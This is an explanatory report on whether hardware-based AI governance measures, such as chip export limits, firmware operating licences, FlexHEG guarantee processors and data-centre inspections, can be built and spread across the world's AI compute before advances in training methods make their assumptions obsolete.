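# Can hardware-based AI governance be deployed before AI progress makes it obsolete?

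## What is the lead-time problem in hardware-based AI governance?

Hardware-based AI governance is the attempt to control how people develop and use artificial intelligence by regulating the chips it runs on. Governments already limit where companies may sell the most powerful chips. Researchers have proposed going further, with chips that can send proof of what software they are running, chips that stop working without a valid licence, and inspections of data centres.

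All of this takes time, and a rule that fits one year's chips and training methods may come into force after developers have moved on to others. A measure's lead time is how long it takes, once decided on, to cover enough computing power to be effective. The lead-time problem is the risk that the facts behind the measure will no longer be true by then.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power needed to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors specialised for AI work in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing images on a screen.

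During training, a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few GPUs. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models at once.

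Most proposals target training because it is the stage that needs a large, conspicuous facility. It is also the last point at which control is fairly easy, since a finished model is a file that its owner can copy. According to Barnett, the leading openly released models are about one terabyte in size, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for regulating compute. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so governments have few ways to restrict them after publication. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with finite capacity, and no one else can use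 that capacity while one person is using it.

Large amounts of compute are detectable, in their account, because the facilities are so big. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading-edge chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

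Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 30 per cent of it. At that rate, 20,000 chips need about 195 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Twenty chips would need more than five hundred years. Anyone training at that scale with H100s therefore had to assemble thousands of them, so a regulator who knew where the large clusters were could tell roughly who was able to carry out such a run.

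The concentrated supply chain also helps. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the circuit patterns, it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They also estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips, so rules for them can leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

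Sastry and colleagues point out several gaps in the case. Finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do. AlphaFold 2, for example, reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with less than 10^23 FLOP. The case also depends on circumstances that change, which matters more for timing. Sastry and colleagues expect training at any given level of performance to need less, cheaper and more decentralised compute each year, and to be "consequently somewhat less governable".

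### Three families of measure

Export limits are the oldest type of hardware-based control in actual use. Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence to sell China chips above set performance levels. It has had to revise the rules repeatedly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a revision to stop customers from getting round the limits by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists new licence requirements for shipments to five more countries, among them Malaysia and Brazil. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a reason to expect more revisions. As chips and algorithms improve, a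 given dangerous capability requires less hardware, so controls that aim to deny that capability have to keep expanding.

On-chip mechanisms are functions inside an AI chip, or in hardware attached to it, that verify or restrict how someone uses the chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) divides them into verification and operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user prove a claim about a workload, such as how much computation a training run took, without handing over code or data. It relies on remote attestation, in which the chip sends cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running. An operating licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and the chip will not work properly without it. Location verification, which checks which country or site a chip is in, can also run on the chip. A server sends a signal and times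 the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among US policymakers in using location verification to catch smugglers.

Chips on sale already have some of the necessary parts, but their makers did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore proposes a staged rollout, in which early versions could arrive through updates to firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. Later chips would be tamper-evident, showing lasting signs of interference, and eventually tamper-proof, able to withstand it.

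Data-centre verification works from outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator can keep a register of workloads to show what the chips are doing. A verifier re-runs a sample of them on computers both sides trust, and adds up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to hide a prohibited training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions power draw, heat and network traffic as evidence available from the perimeter. Inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research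 first.

On-chip mechanisms and data-centre verification are often used to enforce a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

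### Three durations

Whether a measure arrives in time depends on how three periods compare.

Build time is the time from the decision until a working version exists. For a new chip function, it includes design, security testing and preparing a factory for production. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. Build time for an export limit is mostly spent on drafting, and for inspections mostly on negotiation.

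Spread time runs from that first working version until the measure covers enough of the installed base, which is all AI chips in use, counted by their total computing power. Building the measure into new chips does not add it to chips already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a resulting transition in which much of the world's compute lies outside any hardware regime, with the ungoverned share falling as newer chips spread. The coverage needed depends on the purpose. A measure against smuggling is useful as soon as newly exported chips carry it. An agreement between rival states needs far more coverage because, as Barnett notes, even a small share of untracked chips can be enough for a secret training run.

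The remaining period is the life of the measure's design assumptions. A design assumption is a fact about AI or chips that must stay true for the measure to work as intended. Call build time *B*, spread time *S*, and the time from the decision until an essential assumption fails *L*. There is a mismatch when

*B* + *S* > *L*.

If the inequality is reversed, the measure remains useful at full coverage for *L* − (*B* + *S*), which may still be too short to justify the cost.

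One mechanism in the CNAS working paper would let chips communicate at high speed with only a limited number of others, which would cap the size of the training cluster that a buyer of exported chips could assemble. The cap assumes that training a frontier model requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers need two years to build the mechanism and that capped chips need another three to make up most of the installed base. Suppose also that low-communication training, in which distant sites train one model together but exchange data only occasionally, becomes good enough for frontier models in year four. Most chips would then be capped in year five, a year after the cap had stopped preventing anything. If training methods had changed in year nine instead, the cap would have had four useful years. The paper proposes letting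 exporters update the limit on chips already sold, which is meant to lengthen *L* and would leave *B* and *S* unchanged.

Counting the delay from the decision understates it, because deciding also takes time. A version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on detecting the diversion of exported AI chips, existed in May 2025. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill was still under negotiation in November 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its main requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, complains that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than Rehman's own forecast for AI.

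*L* is the hardest of the three to estimate. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, since nobody knows, for instance, how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments may discover only afterwards that they have passed a limit. *L* also depends on the government's goal. If the goal is to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability, every improvement in training methods makes that harder. If the goal is to oversee whoever is at the frontier, Sastry and colleagues argue fairly convincingly that the most capable models will keep coming from the few developers with the most compute for as long as adding compute keeps improving models. That argument is much weaker once models well behind the frontier are dangerous too. Barnett argues that a training threshold works only while the models that people can train below it remain safe.

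### The assumptions at stake

Four design assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. A given capability needs a known amount of compute. Every compute threshold relies on this. What undermines it is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which rises as methods and data improve (Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year for the resulting fall in compute needs). If a tenth of the compute comes to yield the same model, the 195-day run on 20,000 chips takes under three weeks, or 2,000 chips can do it in the original time. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can substitute inference for training, by having a model compute for longer on each problem, and a threshold on training compute leaves that out.

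2. Training happens in large clusters. Detecting big facilities, capping connections between chips and exempting small data centres from inspection all presuppose it. If developers can divide a run among many modest sites, each one may look harmless, and the inspectors have many more places to visit.

3. The regulated specification tracks usefulness for AI. An export limit sorts chips by measurable properties such as operations per second. It loses its effect if buyers can get similar results from larger numbers of permitted chips, or from designs that are strong in some respect that the rule ignores.

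4. Few firms and countries make the chips. A handful of governments can require a new function in every advanced chip only while a handful of companies produce them. Ansari regards this as the contingency on which the entire architecture rests. It has to hold through both *B* and *S*, because a buyer who dislikes the mechanism will otherwise go to a supplier that leaves it out.

No measure needs all four assumptions. Location verification, for example, works however developers train their models, but it needs manufacturers who will install it. A compute threshold that inspectors enforce in data centres doesn't need new chips, but it depends heavily on what a given amount of compute can achieve and on training staying in places that inspectors visit. For each measure, *L* is the time until the first of the assumptions it needs fails. The question is which measures, if any, can cover enough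 of the world's compute before that happens.

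## How long does it take to build a governance mechanism into an AI chip?

How long an on-chip mechanism takes to build depends mostly on whether it is firmware or circuitry. Manufacturers can send new firmware to chips that customers already own, but a new circuit requires a new chip. A major change to a leading-edge chip takes about three years, whatever the new circuit is for.

### The chip design cycle

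Chip companies rarely publish their schedules, so the stage durations below are rules of thumb for a large data-centre processor. In practice, the stages overlap.

Engineers first decide what the chip's main blocks do and how they connect (the architecture), which takes roughly six months to a year. They then describe each block's behaviour in code (logic design) and simulate that code to find mistakes before manufacturing (verification). These two stages run side by side for a year or more.

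The engineers then spend perhaps three to six months turning the logic into a final layout, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. They send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, after which any change to the circuits requires a new production run. Fabrication takes about three to five months for the most advanced chips because each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps. Packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory in one unit, takes another month or two. Qualification can easily take six months, as the company runs real workloads on the first samples and tests how heat and ageing affect them. If it finds a serious error, it has to correct the layout and have the chip fabricated again.

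A major architectural change at Nvidia takes about three years from design to rollout, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Part II* of a series of reports on hardware guarantees. The figure comes from a footnote that credits only "some sources", since Nvidia keeps its timelines private. This evidence is thin, but the figure agrees with the total duration of the individual stages.

Nvidia nevertheless releases new data-centre products about once a year. In March 2025 it announced Rubin for the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028. It can do this because it works on several generations at once. If each takes three years and one comes out every year, about three are in progress at any time. Some releases also extend an existing architecture, as Rubin Ultra extends Rubin. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forum post from early 2026 that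 forecasts how soon these mechanisms could arrive, puts new Nvidia architectures one to two years apart.

A new security feature therefore has to be planned long before the chip launches. On a three-year cycle, a major feature for Feynman had to be in the plans in 2025. If Congress settled on a requirement in December 2026, it would reach customers around the end of 2029, in whatever follows Feynman. A small block that barely interacts with the rest of the chip might be added until shortly before tape-out, which comes perhaps a year before launch, so Rubin Ultra is probably already closed to new circuits. After tape-out, only firmware and separate components on the circuit board can still change. A feature that just misses one architecture has to wait a year or two for the next.

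AI tools may shorten some of these stages. Google has used AI for several years to lay out parts of its own AI chips, and language models can write and check logic code. But faster design would not speed up fabrication. Suppose design and verification take 24 of the 36 months, and everything from fabrication to qualification takes the other 12. Doubling the speed of design and verification would cut the total to 24 months, and making them ten times faster would still leave more than 14. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* raises the possibility that capable AI will speed up work on governance hardware but doesn't estimate by how much. The same tools would presumably speed up the next AI chips and models as well, so *L* could shrink along with *B*.

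### Firmware-only licences

The quickest design needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of the operating licence, known as offline licensing. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file cryptographically so that nobody else can produce a valid one.

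When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the licence's signature is valid, that the licence belongs to this chip, and that its serial number is higher than any the chip has accepted. The firmware then records the serial number permanently and subtracts clock cycles from the allowance as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The permanent record takes up scarce space. Petrie suggests keeping it in microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on an H100 running at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second. If each licence used up one fuse, a hundred fuses would run out in less than two years. Petrie proposes making each licence last longer, but a regulator who wants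 to shut a chip down would then have to wait longer for its current licence to run out.

Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept, six months for a more robust version and deployment within a year in the best case. The chip must already be able to verify its firmware before running it, refuse older versions and store data where an attacker cannot easily change it. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 can do all of this. Petrie thinks the mechanism is probably simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia implemented in 2021, because the firmware does not have to distinguish between types of workload.

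But only the manufacturer can do this work, because the chip rejects firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Petrie's best case would have put licences on chips by spring 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that require research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A government can learn little about timing from a one-year estimate if no manufacturer has agreed to start.

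A firmware licence also offers limited security. An attacker with physical access and good equipment could probably defeat it on a single chip. Petrie hopes that doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be too difficult for most buyers. That level of security may be good enough against smugglers, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between states that can afford specialised laboratories.

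### Tamper-evident processors

CNAS proposes moving the licence check into a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware, software and, where required, licence were up to date. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence instead falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Licences based on clock cycles only limit how long a chip runs. Enforcing a compute threshold on the chip requires FLOP metering, which counts the operations the chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the least secure, because the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them. To measure a whole training run, someone also has to work out which chips were training the same model and add up the readings from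 thousands of them without counting any operation twice.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is an attempt to handle such problems with a separate computer beside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the AI chip from interference. The rules could change after installation if enough of the parties named in advance approved the update, which matters because the device may still be in use after training methods have changed.

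In the stronger version of the design, all data going in or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest achieving this by replacing the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. The controller is separate from the AI chip, so a third party might be able to build the replacement without waiting for Nvidia to redesign anything. The designers could also start from open-source security processors such as OpenTitan, which Ansari mentions as a recommended basis.

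How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the developer wants to prove. For claims about past training, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient, because nobody could interfere with a large number of devices without inspectors finding out. Ansari likewise argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, comparing it to nuclear inspections. A state can still attack its own chips, but it has to expect inspectors to find the damage. This standard makes the enclosure considerably easier to engineer, but the state has to let inspectors into its data centres.

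### Tamper-proof chips

A promise about future use needs more protection than evidence of tampering, because a government that openly breaks an agreement can keep using the chips after the tampering is discovered. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that detects an intrusion and permanently disables the AI chip before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract secret keys.

Such enclosures are especially hard to fit around AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, notes that these chips require heavy cooling and very fast connections to their neighbours, so both heat and data have to cross the sealed boundary. It also finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. The enclosures also have to suit data-centre operators, who would dislike a device that destroys an expensive chip by mistake. Petrie and Aarne therefore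 want false alarms to be rare, and they aim for an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical scenarios.

In the design that Ansari describes, embedded off-switches are thousands of small security blocks spread across the surface of the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block checks licences independently and has its own usage allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip starts making errors. An attacker therefore has to defeat many blocks rather than a single enclosure.

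The blocks take up little room. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add the usual defences against physical attacks, which take up space and use power in payment cards and similar devices. Even if each block needed several times as many transistors, together they would use only a few per cent of the chip's total. The schedule is a bigger obstacle, because designers have to include the blocks from early on and no update can add them to an existing chip.

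### Comparing the published estimates

The published lead times run from less than a year to twelve years. Much of the spread comes from what each figure includes.

| Source | Mechanism | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | Firmware-only licence | Within a year at best | Development and first deployment |
| CNAS | Secure hardware, including tamper-proofing | 18 months to 4 years | Technical work by leading firms |
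| Scher and Thiergart | Added secure processor and enclosure | 1 to 3 years | Development of the added hardware |
| Scher and Thiergart | Mechanism built into new chips | 2 to 5 years | Development and saturation of the stock |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | Changes to all leading designs |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | The same, plus displacement of older chips at the frontier |
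| Ansari | On-chip metering and similar mechanisms | 5.5 to 8 years | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* | Tamper-proof chips | 6 to 12 years | Development, then replacement of chips at major data centres |

Several of these estimates draw on the same 2024 CNAS report, so they are not independent. Ansari takes both parts of the estimate from it. Petrie cites it for the view that a hardware version of offline licensing could follow the firmware version in two to four years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* also starts from it. The three main estimates for new hardware come from CNAS, from Scher and Thiergart, and from Petrie and Aarne. All three rest on expert judgement because nobody has yet built such a mechanism into a leading AI chip.

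Later authors also disagree about what the CNAS report estimates. The report's summary explicitly includes tamper-proofing in the 18 months to four years. Ansari gives the same range but also attributes to CNAS a further four years for sufficiently widespread deployment. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a table in the full report allows four to eight years for the technical development of tamper-proof chips alone.

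The eight-year figure might be the sum of Ansari's four years of development and four of deployment. If so, the post counts deployment twice, because it subtracts a year for recent progress and then adds three to five years for replacing chips to get 6 to 12 years. Alternatively, the longer range might apply only to the hardest of the three settings CNAS considers, in which the chip's owner openly attacks it. In that case, the post's reading would be right and the headline figure would be too optimistic for treaties. The range of 18 months to four years, which covers *B* but not *S*, is safer to attribute to CNAS because it appears in the report's summary.

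The estimates of *B* for new hardware are reasonably close, at between one and four years. Petrie and Aarne themselves cite three years for major changes at Nvidia, so a year is realistic inside the AI chip only for a minor change or a feature the manufacturer has already been working on. A year is more believable for hardware that goes beside the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

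RISC-V International's *Research Consortium Sets Standards in the Field of Open Source Hardware* reports that a European research consortium defined, designed and manufactured a prototype security chip within two years. The chip speeds up cryptographic operations and has some tamper-resistant functions, so it resembles the core of a guarantee processor. But it does not have to keep up with the data flowing through an AI cluster, and a prototype needs more work before data centres can install it by the hundred thousand. Two years therefore looks like a reasonable lower estimate for developing a separate processor from scratch.

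Separate security chips have also been installed at large scale. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing Trust and Transparency*, the company builds its own tamper-resistant security module into every new Azure server. But Microsoft wants the module there because it protects customers' cryptographic keys. A governance mechanism has to work even though the chip's owner may want to remove it, and most of the extra development time goes into protecting it from the owner.

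The low end of Scher and Thiergart's range for new chips seems too short, because it allows only two years for development and saturation together. Petrie and Aarne, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that a new generation takes 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch to make the previous one useless for frontier development. At that rate, the old chips would still be useful for frontier development after two years, even if developing the new ones took no time. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and governments that wanted to could retire old chips early, but ordinary replacement would be too slow to meet the two-year estimate.

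The longer estimates may still be too short, because they leave out several delays. Petrie and Aarne start counting when the manufacturer begins active work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* adds about a year for drafting a policy and telling chip companies what to build. Testing can add more time if reviewers find a flaw in the circuits themselves, because the corrected chip has to be manufactured again. CNAS wants the US government to pay outside researchers for finding weaknesses before anyone relies on the mechanisms in hostile settings, a sensible step that also takes time.

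The order of the work could matter more than any of this. If Nvidia developed the security hardware and the chip around it in parallel, the three-year design cycle might cover both. If it waited for proven security hardware before starting on the chip, *B* would be seven years, with four for the security hardware (the upper CNAS estimate) and three for the chip. A cautious manufacturer has good reason to wait, because a faulty security module could delay its main product.

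### FlexHEG in 2026

Hardly anyone is doing this work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 from two funders of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the reports by Petrie and Aarne. According to the post, no FlexHEG projects were active by early 2026 and the technology was not ready for deployment.

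The post blames weak incentives. Hardware security is expensive to develop and brings in little revenue. For comparison, designing a single leading-edge chip typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading chip companies have not led work on tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware, although CNAS assumed they would. A few startups are working on parts of the problem, including Tamper Sec, which is developing physical defences that operators can retrofit to existing servers. AI companies might pay for such products to protect their model weights from theft. The post gives a 50 per cent chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030.

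*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that because of the long lead times, research on these mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". It says researchers should develop the tools now so that governments can decide later whether to use them. CNAS similarly argues for installing the security features early and leaving them unused until a government needs them. Both proposals remove *B* from the delay after a decision, which probably saves more time than any realistic speed-up in chip design would. They also require someone to pay for the hardware years before it is legally required.

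Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment so that FlexHEG could go into the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. The integrated version is now almost certain to miss that target. They estimate that getting the mechanism into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, so if a manufacturer began in December 2026, the work would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.

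## How long until most of the world's AI compute carries the mechanism?

When a manufacturer first ships chips with a governance mechanism, nearly all of the world's AI compute still lacks it, and the older chips keep working for years. But companies are adding AI compute so fast that the older chips soon make up a small part of the total. How fast the mechanism spreads depends mainly on that growth rate, and much less on how long chips last.

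### The installed base

Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100 equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to install, and around 12 million if they take six.

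Epoch AI earlier found that the world's total AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the latest figures are lower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. If sales grow at a steady rate, total capacity soon grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives a similar figure of 2.6-fold for compute capacity. Nine months is therefore a reasonable doubling time for the total too. It may prove too long, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July 2026.

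If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 will become about 50 million by the end of 2026, though this may be an underestimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites, including some under construction, had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. This implies a total of about 44 million in July, which is more than 2.5-fold annual growth would produce by then. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the projection and the July total are compatible.

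### The turnover formula

Suppose that from year zero every new chip carries the mechanism, and that nobody retires an old one. Call the installed base at year zero *K*. If the total doubles every *T* years, it is *K* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. The old chips still amount to *K*, so the ungoverned share is

*K* / (*K* × 2^(*t*/*T*)) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

| Years since year zero | *T* = 2 years | *T* = 1 year | *T* = 9 months (recent rate) |
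|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 35% | 13% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% | 2.5% |

Rearranging the formula gives the spread time *S* needed to bring the ungoverned share down to any level *u*:

*S* = *T* × log₂(1/*u*).

If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, the mechanism covers half of it after nine months, 90 per cent after two and a half years and 99 per cent after five. Ansari allows four years for deployment, by which time coverage would exceed 97 per cent. That level of coverage seems about right for a treaty between rivals.

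These results are somewhat optimistic because manufacturers take time to switch to a new chip. Nvidia's first H100 sales came in the third quarter of 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the company kept selling the previous model, the A100, until the end of 2023. Quarterly H100 sales did not add more computing power than A100 sales until early 2023. An older Epoch AI estimate, made when Nvidia's cumulative compute was growing 2.3-fold a year, found that older generations tended to fall below half of that compute about four years after their introduction. If a successor arrives one to two years into that period, it needs another two or three years to reach half, whereas the formula would have given ten months at that growth rate. It is safer to add at least a year to the figures in the table.

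Some manufacturers may also leave the mechanism out. If only a fraction *c* of new compute carries it, the ungoverned share is 1 − *c*(1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*)), which never falls below 1 − *c*. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. If Nvidia alone installed the mechanism and kept that share, the mechanism would cover half of the world's AI compute after about two years, and coverage would then level off just above 60 per cent.

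### How long old chips stay in use

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a US academic cluster whose operators replaced 0.36 per cent of their A100s and 0.82 per cent of their H100s per year. The records cover only six replacements, so the H100 figure in particular is rough. Google's cloud service did not shut down its last P100s until September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 eight years after launch. Zeoli says that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Chips bought some years after launch would have been in service for less time.

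Companies assume shorter lives for depreciation, which spreads a machine's cost over the years they expect to use it. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened that period for their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s. Since then, according to filings quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon has moved back below six years, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta has gone up to 5.5.

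Some investors think even five years is too long. One critic, Brightman, thinks AI hardware stops covering its full costs well before then (Fortune 2026). *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) describes a similar dispute. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal thinks old chips can still work without having earned back their cost.

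For governance, whether old chips still work matters more than whether they are economical to run. A company may drop a chip after three years because a newer one does the same job with less electricity, but a government that wants to train a model in secret can accept the higher electricity bill. Three to six years is a fair range for ordinary commercial service, but the seven to nine years in Zeoli's examples are a better guide for chips that someone is determined to keep.

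Retirement makes little difference to the ungoverned share at first. The formula accounts for it if the result is multiplied by the fraction of year-zero compute (the compute in use at year zero) that is still running, and *T* describes the growth of chips in use. When the total grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of it is less than a year old, so most year-zero compute is far from retirement. If every chip serves for six years, 98 per cent of year-zero compute is still running after two years and 84 per cent after four. The ungoverned share is then 16 per cent after two years and 2 per cent after four, almost the same as with no retirement. With a three-year life, it is 10 per cent after two years and zero after three.

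### Share and absolute quantity

Chips without the mechanism could be a small share of the world's AI compute and still provide a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If every later chip had carried a governance mechanism, coverage would have looked nearly complete. Yet on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used, those A100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks, and improving algorithms let the same chips train better models each year.

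As new chips are added after year zero, the old chips' share of compute falls, but their number falls only through retirement. That number also depends on how much the stock grows before year zero. If every new chip had the mechanism from the end of 2026, the stock of chips without it would be about 50 million H100 equivalents. A year's delay would raise that to 125 million. If the mechanism arrived at the end of 2029, after a full chip design cycle, the stock would be about 780 million. The percentages in the table would be the same in all three cases, but a later start would move their dates back.

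Those projections depend on the boom continuing, which is far from certain. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. If the installed base doubled only every two years from now on, manufacturers would sell far fewer chips before the end of 2029, leaving an ungoverned stock of about 140 million H100 equivalents. But those chips would still be half of the total at the end of 2031 if nobody retired any. A slowdown during the build time therefore leaves fewer ungoverned chips to outnumber, but if it continues into the spread time, outnumbering them takes longer.

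### Options for chips already in use

A firmware update is the only option that could reach millions of chips within months of being ready. An update for the H100 and its successors would cover most of Nvidia's installed compute, because the A100 and other early models are now a small part of the total. Nvidia could therefore, in principle, cover more than half of the world's AI compute without replacing any hardware. But the chips' owners have to install the update. Nvidia could require it for new versions of its software, which would persuade most commercial customers. Customers content with the old software could still skip it, as could anyone planning to break the rules.

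A secure processor retrofitted beside each existing chip, an option Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, would give better security than firmware but would be hard to install. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. With eight chips to a server, technicians would have to open about 450,000 machines for those two models alone, and operators would lose income while each machine was off.

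Scher and Thiergart also describe a change to the network rather than the chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal connections but have only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send out a model's text but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in an ordinary large training run. The equipment needs only minor modifications, but inspectors need physical access to make sure nobody reconnects the cables. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken the limit.

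Either kind of retrofit would go faster if governments started with the biggest users. O'Gara and colleagues recommend this for hardware mechanisms generally, because only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and overseeing them is easier and more desirable than overseeing thousands of startups and academics. But Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

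A retrofit programme would do better to start with the owners of compute than with developers or individual data centres. The 60 or so largest data centres have only 27 per cent of deployed compute. But according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of global compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A US law that applied to these five companies could therefore bring a large part of the installed base into the programme.

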